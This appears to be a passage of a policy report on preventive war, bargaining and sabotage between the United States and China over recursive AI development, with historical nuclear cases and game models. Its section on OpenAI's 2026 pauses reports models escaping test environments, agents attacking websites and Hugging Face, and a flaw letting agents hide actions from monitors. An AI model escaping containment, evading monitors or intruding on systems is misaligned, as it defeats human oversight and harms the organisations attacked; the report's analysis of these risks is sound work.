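Sunk and installment costs do not work here, because they leave a dominant A with the same reasons to trample B as before. A restrained A gains 4 by avoiding an attack, so it would pay up to 4 for an assurance that prevented one. An aggressive A gains 14, because it avoids losing 4 and goes on to win 10, so it would match any payment a restrained A would make. Sunk costs work better for threats, because a state that means to fight usually has more reason to pay than one that is bluffing. In the AI example, developers also have their own reasons to want systems that follow rules, so B would learn little from A's spending on them.

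A public pledge adds a penalty for trampling, but probably not enough to deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. If Delaney is right, other countries could not do much to punish A either once it was dominant.

Reducible costs look more promising because A would lose something concrete. A could put the chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if A attacked B. A could leave the chips there indefinitely, whereas it would expect to get money back at some point, and an aggressive A could wait for the repayment and attack the next day.

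The deposit would still have to be worth more to A than domination. Patell and Guest suggest that it could grow with A's economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A might use its new weapons to take the deposit back, but the country holding it could destroy it at the first sign of an attack, so A would have to strike that country and B at the same moment. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

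A big enough penalty could also reveal A's intentions. Suppose an aggressive A thinks it would lose more than 4 by leaving its advantage unused, because B would catch up. If the penalty is above 14, this A would rather fight now than accept it, so only a restrained A would sign. B could then trust A's signature, but would attack if A refused to sign.

The appendix also lets a restrained A turn aggressive, with probability p, after giving its assurance. B's expected loss from waiting is then p × V_B, so B waits only if p is at most c/V_B, or 20% in the example. Patell and Guest apply this limit even when the penalty is larger than V_D, but in their own game that penalty would also deter a government that became aggressive later. The limit matters when the penalty is too small, or when new leaders value domination more than the two sides expected when they set the penalty.

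### Making domination impossible

A could try to make itself unable to trample B, rather than accept a penalty for doing so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, A could build AI systems that refuse to design weapons for a disarming strike, even when A's own generals ask.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train the refusals out of it. B would need to confirm that the systems it knows about refuse reliably and that A has no others. A could also use AI to invent something that looks harmless and later turn it into a weapon, which might not need AI.

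Recursion makes a guarantee of restraint harder to maintain because AI systems would be building their successors. Through many generations, each system would have to refuse to help build one that lacked the guarantee. A guarantee that nobody could remove would also be dangerous. It could prevent developers from correcting a system whose goals turned out to be wrong, and people could use the same technique to lock in bad rules permanently.

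A could instead build the limits into its weapons. In 1986 Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A might try to fake an attack to trigger its own shields, and B might try to keep them from detecting a real one. A limit on location would be simpler, because a missile that disabled itself on entering B's airspace would only need to detect its location. Either way, B would have to be sure that most of A's arsenal had such limits.

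Another proposal is a switch that would cut the power to A's military data centres if sensors detected a first strike by A. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a similar automatic rule. Any participant could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Such a rule would be much riskier for data centres, because B could disarm A by faking the evidence.

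### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think a government could start with more ordinary measures. It could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of using force sparingly, and give its legislature more control over first strikes.

Laws meant to restrain A could leave gaps. One American bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons could be over in hours and involve no troops, so it might not count. An American president can also keep most of Congress from learning about a covert operation, in some circumstances indefinitely. Closing these gaps would make it politically harder to attack another country, but a rush to regulate AI-designed weapons might also convince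 B that A was about to have some.

None of these measures would be enough for a rival that was certain A would dominate it. Patell and Guest conclude that a believable commitment would be very hard to make in that case, and might need new technology as well as great political effort. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether A would dominate it.

In the example, B attacks only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will gain a decisive advantage and use it against B. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A would get it if so, and a 60% chance that A would then use it against B. The overall chance is about 29%, so B attacks. If A's assurances cut the 60% to 40%, the overall chance falls just below 20% and B waits. If B were certain that A would get the advantage, A would have to cut the 60% to 20%.

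B also needs to trust A only until B catches up. If B expects that to take ten years, A's commitment has to last ten years.

Restraint does not address B's other fear, that A will lose control of its AI. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the original MAIM paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, raised this danger in an essay on 22 November 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If B shares this doubt, it will want a say in whether A builds the system at all.

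### Bargaining over the rise itself

*Bargaining over Power* (Thomas Chadefaux, 2011) models a rising state that can agree to limit its rise. If both sides know all the facts and can negotiate over the sources of their power, a shift in power never leads to war in the model, because the rising state would rather have a smaller rise with peace than a larger one with war. States have accepted demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to avoid being attacked.

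Suppose A can choose how quickly to rise in the jump case, where its chance of winning a war starts at 0.5 and would otherwise reach 0.95 in a year. If A gives B the whole benefit each year for three years, its chance can rise to about 0.58, then 0.66, then 0.76 without B attacking. B is then too weak to gain from attacking to prevent a final jump to 0.95. A becomes just as dominant in four years instead of one, and gets a total of 7, compared with 3 from a war.

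A's promise to go slowly is easier to believe than a promise to treat B well once A is dominant, because A would have to break the first promise while B could still attack. B does not need to trust A's future leaders, but it does need to see any acceleration before A gains from it, so the monitoring problems described earlier remain. A must also be able to slow its rise in fairly small steps. A yearly limit on computing power would allow that, but not if a single breakthrough gave A most of its new power at once.

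Chadefaux thinks negotiations over power can fail because of third parties, domestic politics or the difficulty of trading power for other goods. AI presents all these problems. If A and B both slowed down, another country might overtake them. VOA reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants the country to urgently pause advanced AI development. The chips A would use for recursion also earn money from customers, so A can't give up that power without losing income.

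William Spaniel studies a related bargain in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), in which one state (B) pays another (A) not to build nuclear weapons. Suppose new weapons would cost A 0.5 to build and would raise its yearly share of the benefit from 0.5 to 0.6, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra share is worth 0.9 today, so A would gain 0.4 by building. B can match that gain by giving A an extra 0.04 a year, which costs B 0.4 today instead of the 0.9 it would lose if A built the weapons. A doesn't build because it would lose the payments, and B keeps paying because A could still build.

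The more power recursion would give A, the more B must pay A to forgo it. If recursion cost A 1 and gave it the whole benefit from next year on, it would be worth 3.5 to A. B would have to pay 0.35 a year to prevent it, leaving itself only 0.15. Even if B had no way to stop A, it would do better to pay, since it would keep a total of 1.5 instead of the 0.5 from one last equal share. If B could credibly threaten to attack, A would settle for much less. A rival that hopes to deter recursion by sabotage could therefore combine its threat with an offer of payment for stopping.

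The payments work only if each side expects the other to have a reason to continue. In an earlier article, *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (2015), Spaniel shows how a bargain can fail if B cannot attack today but will be able to later. A expects the payments to stop once B's threat becomes believable, so it arms while it still can. He applies this to the Soviet bomb of 1949. The United States was too tired of war to attack in the late 1940s, but Soviet leaders feared that this would not last. The same could happen with MAIM if B announced that its means of sabotage would be ready in two years, because A would have a reason to finish recursion before then.

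Sharing recursion could satisfy Chadefaux's condition in a different way, by making B stronger as A rises. A could give B a copy of each new generation of AI before starting on the next. If A stopped sending copies, it would be only one generation ahead, and B could still attack. But each generation would have to be a fairly small step, and A would have to be willing to give B, its main rival, systems that could help B attack or overtake A. Slowing down would not require A to share such systems, though a lead that grows slowly can still lead to war if B starts out far ahead and would lose little by fighting.

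### Three alternatives to threatened sabotage

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance in many small steps and to improve much faster in some fields than in others. He thinks no one will gain lasting dominance in a single moment, because new discoveries have to be tested and new products manufactured. He considers a series of smaller threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, the greater danger.

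He considers MAIM dangerous and its threat not credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. He says each would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

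His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would gather better intelligence on AI risks, including accidents and terrorism. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt by spreading out data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing to operate with damaged systems.

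In the models, B can keep a promise not to attack if A's rise is slow enough for the two to adjust their bargain as they go. Mazarr expects this kind of gradual rise. If B's leaders believed that a sharp jump was coming, they would be quick to abandon the promise. Mazarr accepts that leaders could come to believe this, but expects the gradual pace of progress to be obvious enough to calm them. His strategy therefore works better if fears of a sharp jump are exaggerated than if they are correct.

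Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or limit its speed. It would protect the AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled forces.

This lowers a different number in the restraint game, B's loss if A tramples it. If that loss were 10 instead of 20, B would tolerate a 40% chance of being trampled before attacking, rather than 20%, and A would not have to promise anything. But B has to make these preparations itself. An American Rideout would make American leaders less likely to attack out of fear, but Chinese leaders would feel safer only if China prepared too. If recursion produced an advantage that no preparation could reduce, Rideout would help neither country much.

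Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If it would give such an advantage, rivals have good grounds to attack before it is finished. A system that powerful could also escape its makers' control, or give a few people at home enough power to undermine democracy. They think states would do better to agree not to build it, and that each would prefer such an agreement to a race if it could trust the others to comply.

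Of the three strategies, only this one aims to prevent the shift in power altogether. If neither state becomes dominant, B does not have to trust a dominant A, and both avoid losing control of a superintelligence. But A has to give up the most, including whatever peaceful benefits superintelligence would bring, and both sides must be able to detect secret projects. The case for this strategy is strongest if a sharp jump is likely. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, the two states would give up those benefits to avoid a danger they could have managed with smaller sacrifices.

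Some of these measures could be combined. Resilience is central to both Mazarr's strategy and Rideout, and a country could strengthen its power grid while negotiating a limit on recursion. Secrecy is harder to combine with such a limit. Mazarr's protective measures include hiding parts of the AI industry, which would make it harder to prove that nobody was violating the limit.

### The September agreement

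In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the talks by November.

The channel could prevent some mistakes. OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. A quick explanation through the channel might help, but much would depend on what the two governments count as an incident and who answers when the other side calls.

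But the channel would only help B learn what A is doing now. If A expects to become dominant, it has good reason to keep talking whatever it plans to do later, so B can't infer from A's willingness to talk whether A will restrain itself. The channel is also easy to set up and abandon. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* adds that the two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little.

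Regular talks have some value as signals. Patell and Guest think they can partly address the type shift problem, because B can watch for changes in what A's officials want. The two states could also use the talks to negotiate stronger commitments. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

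Since October, the two governments have made some progress on communication but much less on the balance of power. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November. Soon afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still creating the AI channel, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

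On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

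At the Shenzhen meeting, the presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this understanding in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but it did not appear in any written statement. The understanding might reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake, but it does little to solve the commitment problem because a human leader could still use AI to dominate a rival. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

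A Chinese official weighing these signals would probably pay more attention to the chip restrictions. They cost American companies sales, and they widen the gap that worries the official. Washington may have good reasons for them, including security, but they are the opposite of the sharing that could make a rise in power tolerable.

The Shenzhen meeting also illustrated the type shift problem. Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office, and China has to plan for whoever succeeds him.

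### The pauses as signals

OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of this work in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have crossed the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

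In September another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them break out and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October after a pause of 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

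The pauses are useful evidence for anyone who hopes to bargain over the speed of recursion, because they show that a leading company can stop its most important training at short notice and restart it. The pace of research is therefore at least partly a choice. The pauses also show that a company will accept a delay when it is worried enough about its own systems, even with competitors close behind.

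They are much weaker evidence about restraint toward a rival. OpenAI stopped to contain its models, which an aggressive state would want to do as much as a peaceful one. It was also one company acting alone, and it did not promise to stop again if China felt threatened. It stopped for eleven days, but a rise in power might have to be spread over years.

B also could not have relied on what it was told. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to slow down in return might have kept its own training slow for those weeks. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws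 that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

The incidents behind the pauses could even make a rival more anxious. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that an American company might lose control of a much more powerful system, whatever the US government intended. A pause would reassure them only if they knew in advance what would trigger and end it, and could check that it was still in force.

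## How often states have attacked to stop a rival's rise

No state has yet attacked another to stop recursion. The closest comparison is with nuclear weapons programmes. A country that gets the bomb becomes much harder to coerce, its rivals often know that it is trying, and they can bomb its reactors and laboratories until it succeeds. If MAIM's supporters are right about recursion, rivals would have a stronger motive to stop it than to stop a nuclear programme, because a decisive strategic advantage would let its owner dominate everyone else, while a first bomb mainly protects its owner.

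### Counting the attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear facilities that governments carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. Of the factors they tested, three stood out as making a government more likely to consider or carry out an attack: the two countries had fought each other before, the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests were far apart.

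Every new nuclear power shifts the balance, but few have provoked anyone to attack. The United States did not consider bombing British or French reactors. This fits the bargaining model if leaders care about how a rival would use its new power as well as how much it would gain. The United States and China fought in Korea, and their interests often diverge, so they resemble the riskier pairs. But the study concerns targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to whether either of these nuclear powers would attack the other.

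Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) tested the theory more generally in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. The theory is about the shifts in power that leaders expect, but historical data record only the shifts that happened. If B attacks A and stops A's rise, the data show no rise, and the war seems to have had some other cause. Bell and Johnson therefore estimated how much power was likely to shift, and found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger.

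This supports the direction of Fearon's condition, but it does not mean that a large expected shift usually leads to war. War between any two states is rare in any given year. If the normal chance for a pair of rivals is 0.5% a year, a shift that doubles it still leaves a 99% chance of peace that year. Ordinary changes in armies and economies also happen far more slowly than the jump MAIM's supporters fear.

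### What the counts leave out

A count of attacks leaves out the cases where the threat of attack was enough to stop a rival. Suppose 100 countries could each start a programme that would make them much stronger. Sixty of them know that a rival would see the programme and bomb it, so they never start. The other 40 think they can hide theirs, so they go ahead, and their rivals find and attack ten. The count would be ten, even though the threat also prevented 60 programmes.

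A researcher who looks at all 100 countries finds that 10% were attacked. One who looks only at the 40 with programmes finds that 25% were. Neither can tell from these figures that the threat of attack stopped 60 countries from trying. If better spying deterred the other 40 as well, there would be no attacks, and it would look as if states never attack preventively.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a threat can deter a large and visible shift in power. The shifts that should frighten rivals most may therefore be missing from the data, which would make the statistical link between power shifts and war look weaker than it is.

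Counting every country without a bomb as a success for deterrence would be just as wrong. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s partly because of its cost and opposition at home. To tell whether a country was deterred or uninterested, historians need to know what its leaders were thinking. Records of leaders' discussions can help show this, and can also help show why a rival that considered attacking decided not to.

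### The Soviet Union in the late 1940s

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. They expected a large shift in power. Some prominent Americans argued for war before it happened, but President Truman did not attack.

An attack on the Soviet Union would have brought heavy losses. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe despite the bombing. In 1949 a military review concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union. Americans were also tired of war, as Spaniel emphasises.

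The Americans also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first that August. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that can't see clearly what its rival is building can end up attacking on suspicion. Here, poor information helped to keep the peace because the Americans underestimated Soviet progress. If they had known the true date, they would have had a stronger reason to act in 1948.

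Some of the restraint came from non-military concerns. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that recommended a large American military build-up, rejected preventive war partly because Americans would find it unacceptable. The bargaining model can include this objection as a cost of war, but a rival cannot rely on it because it depends on who governs and what voters think.

### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy was alarmed at the prospect of a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials kept studying options, from covert sabotage to air strikes, until September 1964, when President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

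Here the expected shift was smaller. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change much, because the United States would remain vastly stronger and China would have every reason to be careful. China could rebuild its facilities, so bombing them would probably only delay the programme. In the decision rule for sabotage, these points lower both the loss the attacker fears and the share of it an attack would avert.

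American satellites had photographed the test site, but analysts did not know how many other facilities China had, and they wrongly expected its first bomb to use plutonium. An attack might therefore have missed something important. A government considering a strike on an AI project would face the same doubt if it could see the largest data centres but could not tell which ones mattered.

### Iraq in 2003

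The United States attacked Iraq in 2003, but Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Debs and Monteiro use the war as an example of an attack based on suspicion.

In the hidden-project example, B attacked without evidence if it thought A was more than 40% likely to be recursing. If B's leaders expect to lose only 0.5 from the attack instead of 4, the threshold falls to 5%, and weak intelligence is enough to justify a war.

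Members of the Bush administration expected a cheap war, and its budget director talked of $50–60 billion. It cost many times that amount, and nearly 4,500 American soldiers died. If leaders who expected a cost of 0.5 had known that the true cost was ten times larger, they would have needed to be at least 50% sure that Iraq had a programme worth stopping.

Better inspections did not prevent the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active nuclear programme, but American leaders did not accept that as proof that none existed. After years of Iraqi concealment, they saw an empty building as a sign that Iraq had moved something. The case is an imperfect test of the theory because the administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone, and the attacks of September 2001 had made it less willing to accept risks.

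### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and military leaders on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attack on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. At the end of February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again in a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. During that war, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres.

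International inspectors had given outsiders a fairly good view of Iran's programme before the first attack. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the level used in bombs. American intelligence officials had said in March 2025 that they did not think Iran was building a weapon. So the attackers could see that Iran had stopped short of a bomb and how quickly it might finish one. This matches the case in which inspectors confirm that A is not recursing but find that it could start next week.

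Iran had been in roughly this position for several years, so a fall in the expected danger to Israel explains why the attack came in 2025 better than the size of the expected shift does. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences. An attack that would once have brought thousands of rockets down on Israeli cities had become much less dangerous.

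The first attack also made it harder to know what Iran was doing, because Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The second attack, in 2026, came within nine months of the first. This resembles Gibilisco's cycle of repeated strikes, although the second attack's aims went well beyond the nuclear programme.

Iran was negotiating with the United States both times it was attacked. Its experience will make it harder for A to believe that B will leave A alone if A stops. Leaders elsewhere may conclude that it is dangerous to stay one step short of a weapon while negotiating.

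| Case | Expected shift in power | Expected cost of attacking | What the stronger state could see | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Large | Very high | Little, and it expected more time | No |
| China, 1963–64 | Moderate | High | Some facilities and the test site | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | Large, if the programme existed | Low | Little that it trusted | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 | Large in the region | Lower than before | A good deal | Yes |

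The losses a state could expect from attacking seem to be a better guide than the size of the power shift to whether it attacked. Four cases cannot prove this, especially since historians chose to study them because they were dramatic. But the pattern fits the decision rule, in which a change in the risk of a major war can matter more than a large change in what the attacker hopes to prevent.

### What a nuclear-armed target changes

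None of these targets had a nuclear weapon when the stronger state considered attacking. States have been far more cautious once the target had one. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though it was much stronger and China's arsenal was small and vulnerable.

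This is encouraging for anyone worried about a war between the United States and China over AI, and Fearon's argument about second strikes would lead us to expect it. But a nuclear power has very rarely feared seriously that another nuclear power was about to overtake it or escape its control. Suppose this has happened three times, and the true chance of an attack was 30% each time. The chance of no attack in any of the three cases would still be about one in three, so the peaceful record cannot rule out a considerable risk.

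In each historical case, the stronger state considered attacking a weaker one that was catching up. MAIM's supporters describe the reverse, in which the state that has fallen behind attacks the leader. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a precedent for that, but the record on nuclear programmes contains none.

### Why a monopolist might attack

In the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash give the fullest account of when a state might start a war over AI, though they consider such a war unlikely. They set out the conditions that make a preventive attack tempting, then apply them to three scenarios for how the pressure could lead to one.

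Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists their four variables. They fit the decision rule for sabotage closely.

1. The expected shift in power matters because a large, fast and lasting shift leaves the declining state with more to fear.
2. The effectiveness of an attack matters because a strike that fails, or that delays the rival by only a few months, averts little of the loss.
3. The cost includes whatever the rival might do in return.
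4. Leaders also judge how likely it is that the rival will fight them or make excessive demands later. If they think conflict is inevitable, they have less reason to wait.

The risk of preventive war is highest when leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Several of these beliefs have to coincide, which helps explain why war can be unlikely. If a leader had a 50% chance of holding each of the four beliefs independently, the chance of holding all four would be about 6%. In practice, the beliefs tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher.

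Import AI concludes from this that people who warn governments about the power of AI may make an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant is also risky, since they could learn about a rival's lead in the middle of a crisis, with no time to think about it.

Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to keep a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent a rival's monopoly. This seems odd at first, because a state about to fall under a rival's control has more to fear than one about to lose a lead. The bargaining model helps show what their conclusion depends on.

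Take the jump case again, but assume that two equally strong states split the benefit evenly in peacetime. (In the earlier version the rising state made all the demands.) A laggard, B, thinks that with probability q a jump will take A from a 0.5 chance of winning to 0.95. Fighting now is worth 5 − c to B. The best peace is worth this year's whole benefit, plus half of each later year's benefit if the jump doesn't come, or 5.5 − 4.5q in total. B attacks if

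q > (0.5 + c) / 4.5

Suppose A already has its monopoly and a 0.95 chance of winning a war, and its rival will catch up next year with probability q. Fighting now is worth 9.5 − c to A. If A keeps the peace, it gets the whole benefit this year and continues to get all of it afterward unless the rival catches up, in which case it gets half. Peace is therefore worth 10 − 4.5q. Setting the two values equal and solving for q gives the same threshold as for the laggard.

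With a war cost of 2, either state attacks if it thinks the change is more than about 56% likely. In the model, then, a monopolist has no stronger motive to attack than a laggard. If a monopolist is more likely to attack, it must have a lower war cost or be more certain of what will happen.

Both are plausible. A state with AGI might have better weapons and cyber defences, so it could expect to lose less. If it expected to lose 0.5 instead of 2, its threshold would fall from 56% to 22%. It would also know that AGI can be built and roughly what it can do, whereas the laggard has to rely on a forecast about a technology that nobody has seen. The leader would only have to guess whether its rival could copy the achievement, and rivals usually do.

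An article in Lawfare speculates that the monopolist might have targeted bioweapons, millions of expertly piloted drones, and an enormous number of AI systems hacking its enemies' computers. It suggests that such a state might launch a war of conquest before its rivals caught up. It also considers what happens if those rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If there were a 10% chance of a nuclear retaliation that A valued at a loss of 50, A's expected loss from war would rise by 5. The threshold for q would then be above 100% even if A lost nothing else in the war, so A would not attack even if it were certain to lose its lead.

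A monopolist could also stay ahead without going to war, by restricting chip exports, quietly sabotaging its rival's projects or using its lead to grow faster. The American nuclear monopoly is the best historical test of whether a monopolist would attack to keep its lead, and it ended without a war. However, the United States had few bombs and no good way to win quickly, whereas a state with AGI might believe it had enough weapons and a plan to win quickly.

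A monopoly on AGI may have no clear starting point. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The laggard's motive to attack should be strongest in the second phase and the monopolist's in the third. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or without being observed. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they were in, and each could believe it was about to lose.

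### The case for a higher risk

MAIM's supporters expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. This seems to contradict the RAND finding, partly because the two count different things. Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war, while most of the methods on MAIM's escalation ladder fall short of war. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance that China takes action that sets American AI back by at least six months. Someone could accept that estimate and still think war is unlikely.

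*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, counts war as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of the AI. Its discussion of preventive war begins with reasons to doubt the danger. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

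Rendall and his colleagues nevertheless think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders accepted such a risk. President Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even.

The Cuban missile crisis supports their claim about how much risk leaders will run, but also shows how two nuclear powers can bargain over a shift in power. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles before all of them were ready. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, which left time to talk. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States could easily check the Soviet withdrawal from the air, but a promise to stop using AI systems for research would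 be much harder to check.

"Preventive War and the Deterrence of AI Recursion" predicts that the danger of war would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, with each generation rapidly building a better one. Leaders would then lose the disbelief about AI that now protects against war. Estimates based on today's leaders therefore call for caution, because those leaders may change their minds about AI long before they have worked out how to respond to it.

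*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also describes ways war could start without either side fearing that it will be overtaken. AI capabilities are harder to measure than stocks of planes and missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. For example, one side might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks. This is Fearon's problem of private information. The paper adds that Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. A low estimate of the chance of preventive attacks on AI projects would leave out most of the risk from these other causes of war.

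However, the paper gives reasons to doubt that a race to superintelligence has really begun. China does not appear to be trying to beat the United States to it, at least in public, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell fairly advanced chips to China under certain conditions. If neither government is acting as though the winner will rule the world, neither has much reason to start a war over the race. The paper warns that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

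### Games on paper

Game theory is another way to explore a conflict that has not happened. In a paper for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

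Suppose, for illustration, that two states each get a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state then does better by sabotaging, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages it.

MAIM's supporters hope for a better result, but in a single round with simultaneous moves, no state can offer to leave a rival alone on the condition that the rival holds back. The model therefore represents a policy of sabotage well, but it cannot be used to test whether the threat of sabotage would make a rival hold back.

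Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because expecting to meet again usually helps states cooperate.

Wonder weapons could prevent such cooperation by letting one betrayal decide the contest, as it does for Fearon's gunslingers. In the example above, suppose a state that sabotages its rival once can expect mutual sabotage from then on. Cooperation lasts if δ, the weight a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's, is at least one-third. If a breakthrough raises the reward for sabotaging a cooperating rival from 4 to 10, the required δ rises to 0.78, still below the 0.9 used in this report. But if there is also a 20% chance each year that someone's breakthrough ends the contest, the effective weight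 on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.72, which is below the required 0.78, and cooperation breaks down.

Root's last model includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that escape control, which could make cooperation possible. If any sabotage in the original example prolongs a dangerous race and costs each side 2, a state gets 3 when both hold back but only 2 when it alone sabotages, so neither wants to attack first. A state that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets −1 instead of −2. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, in which reassurance can work.

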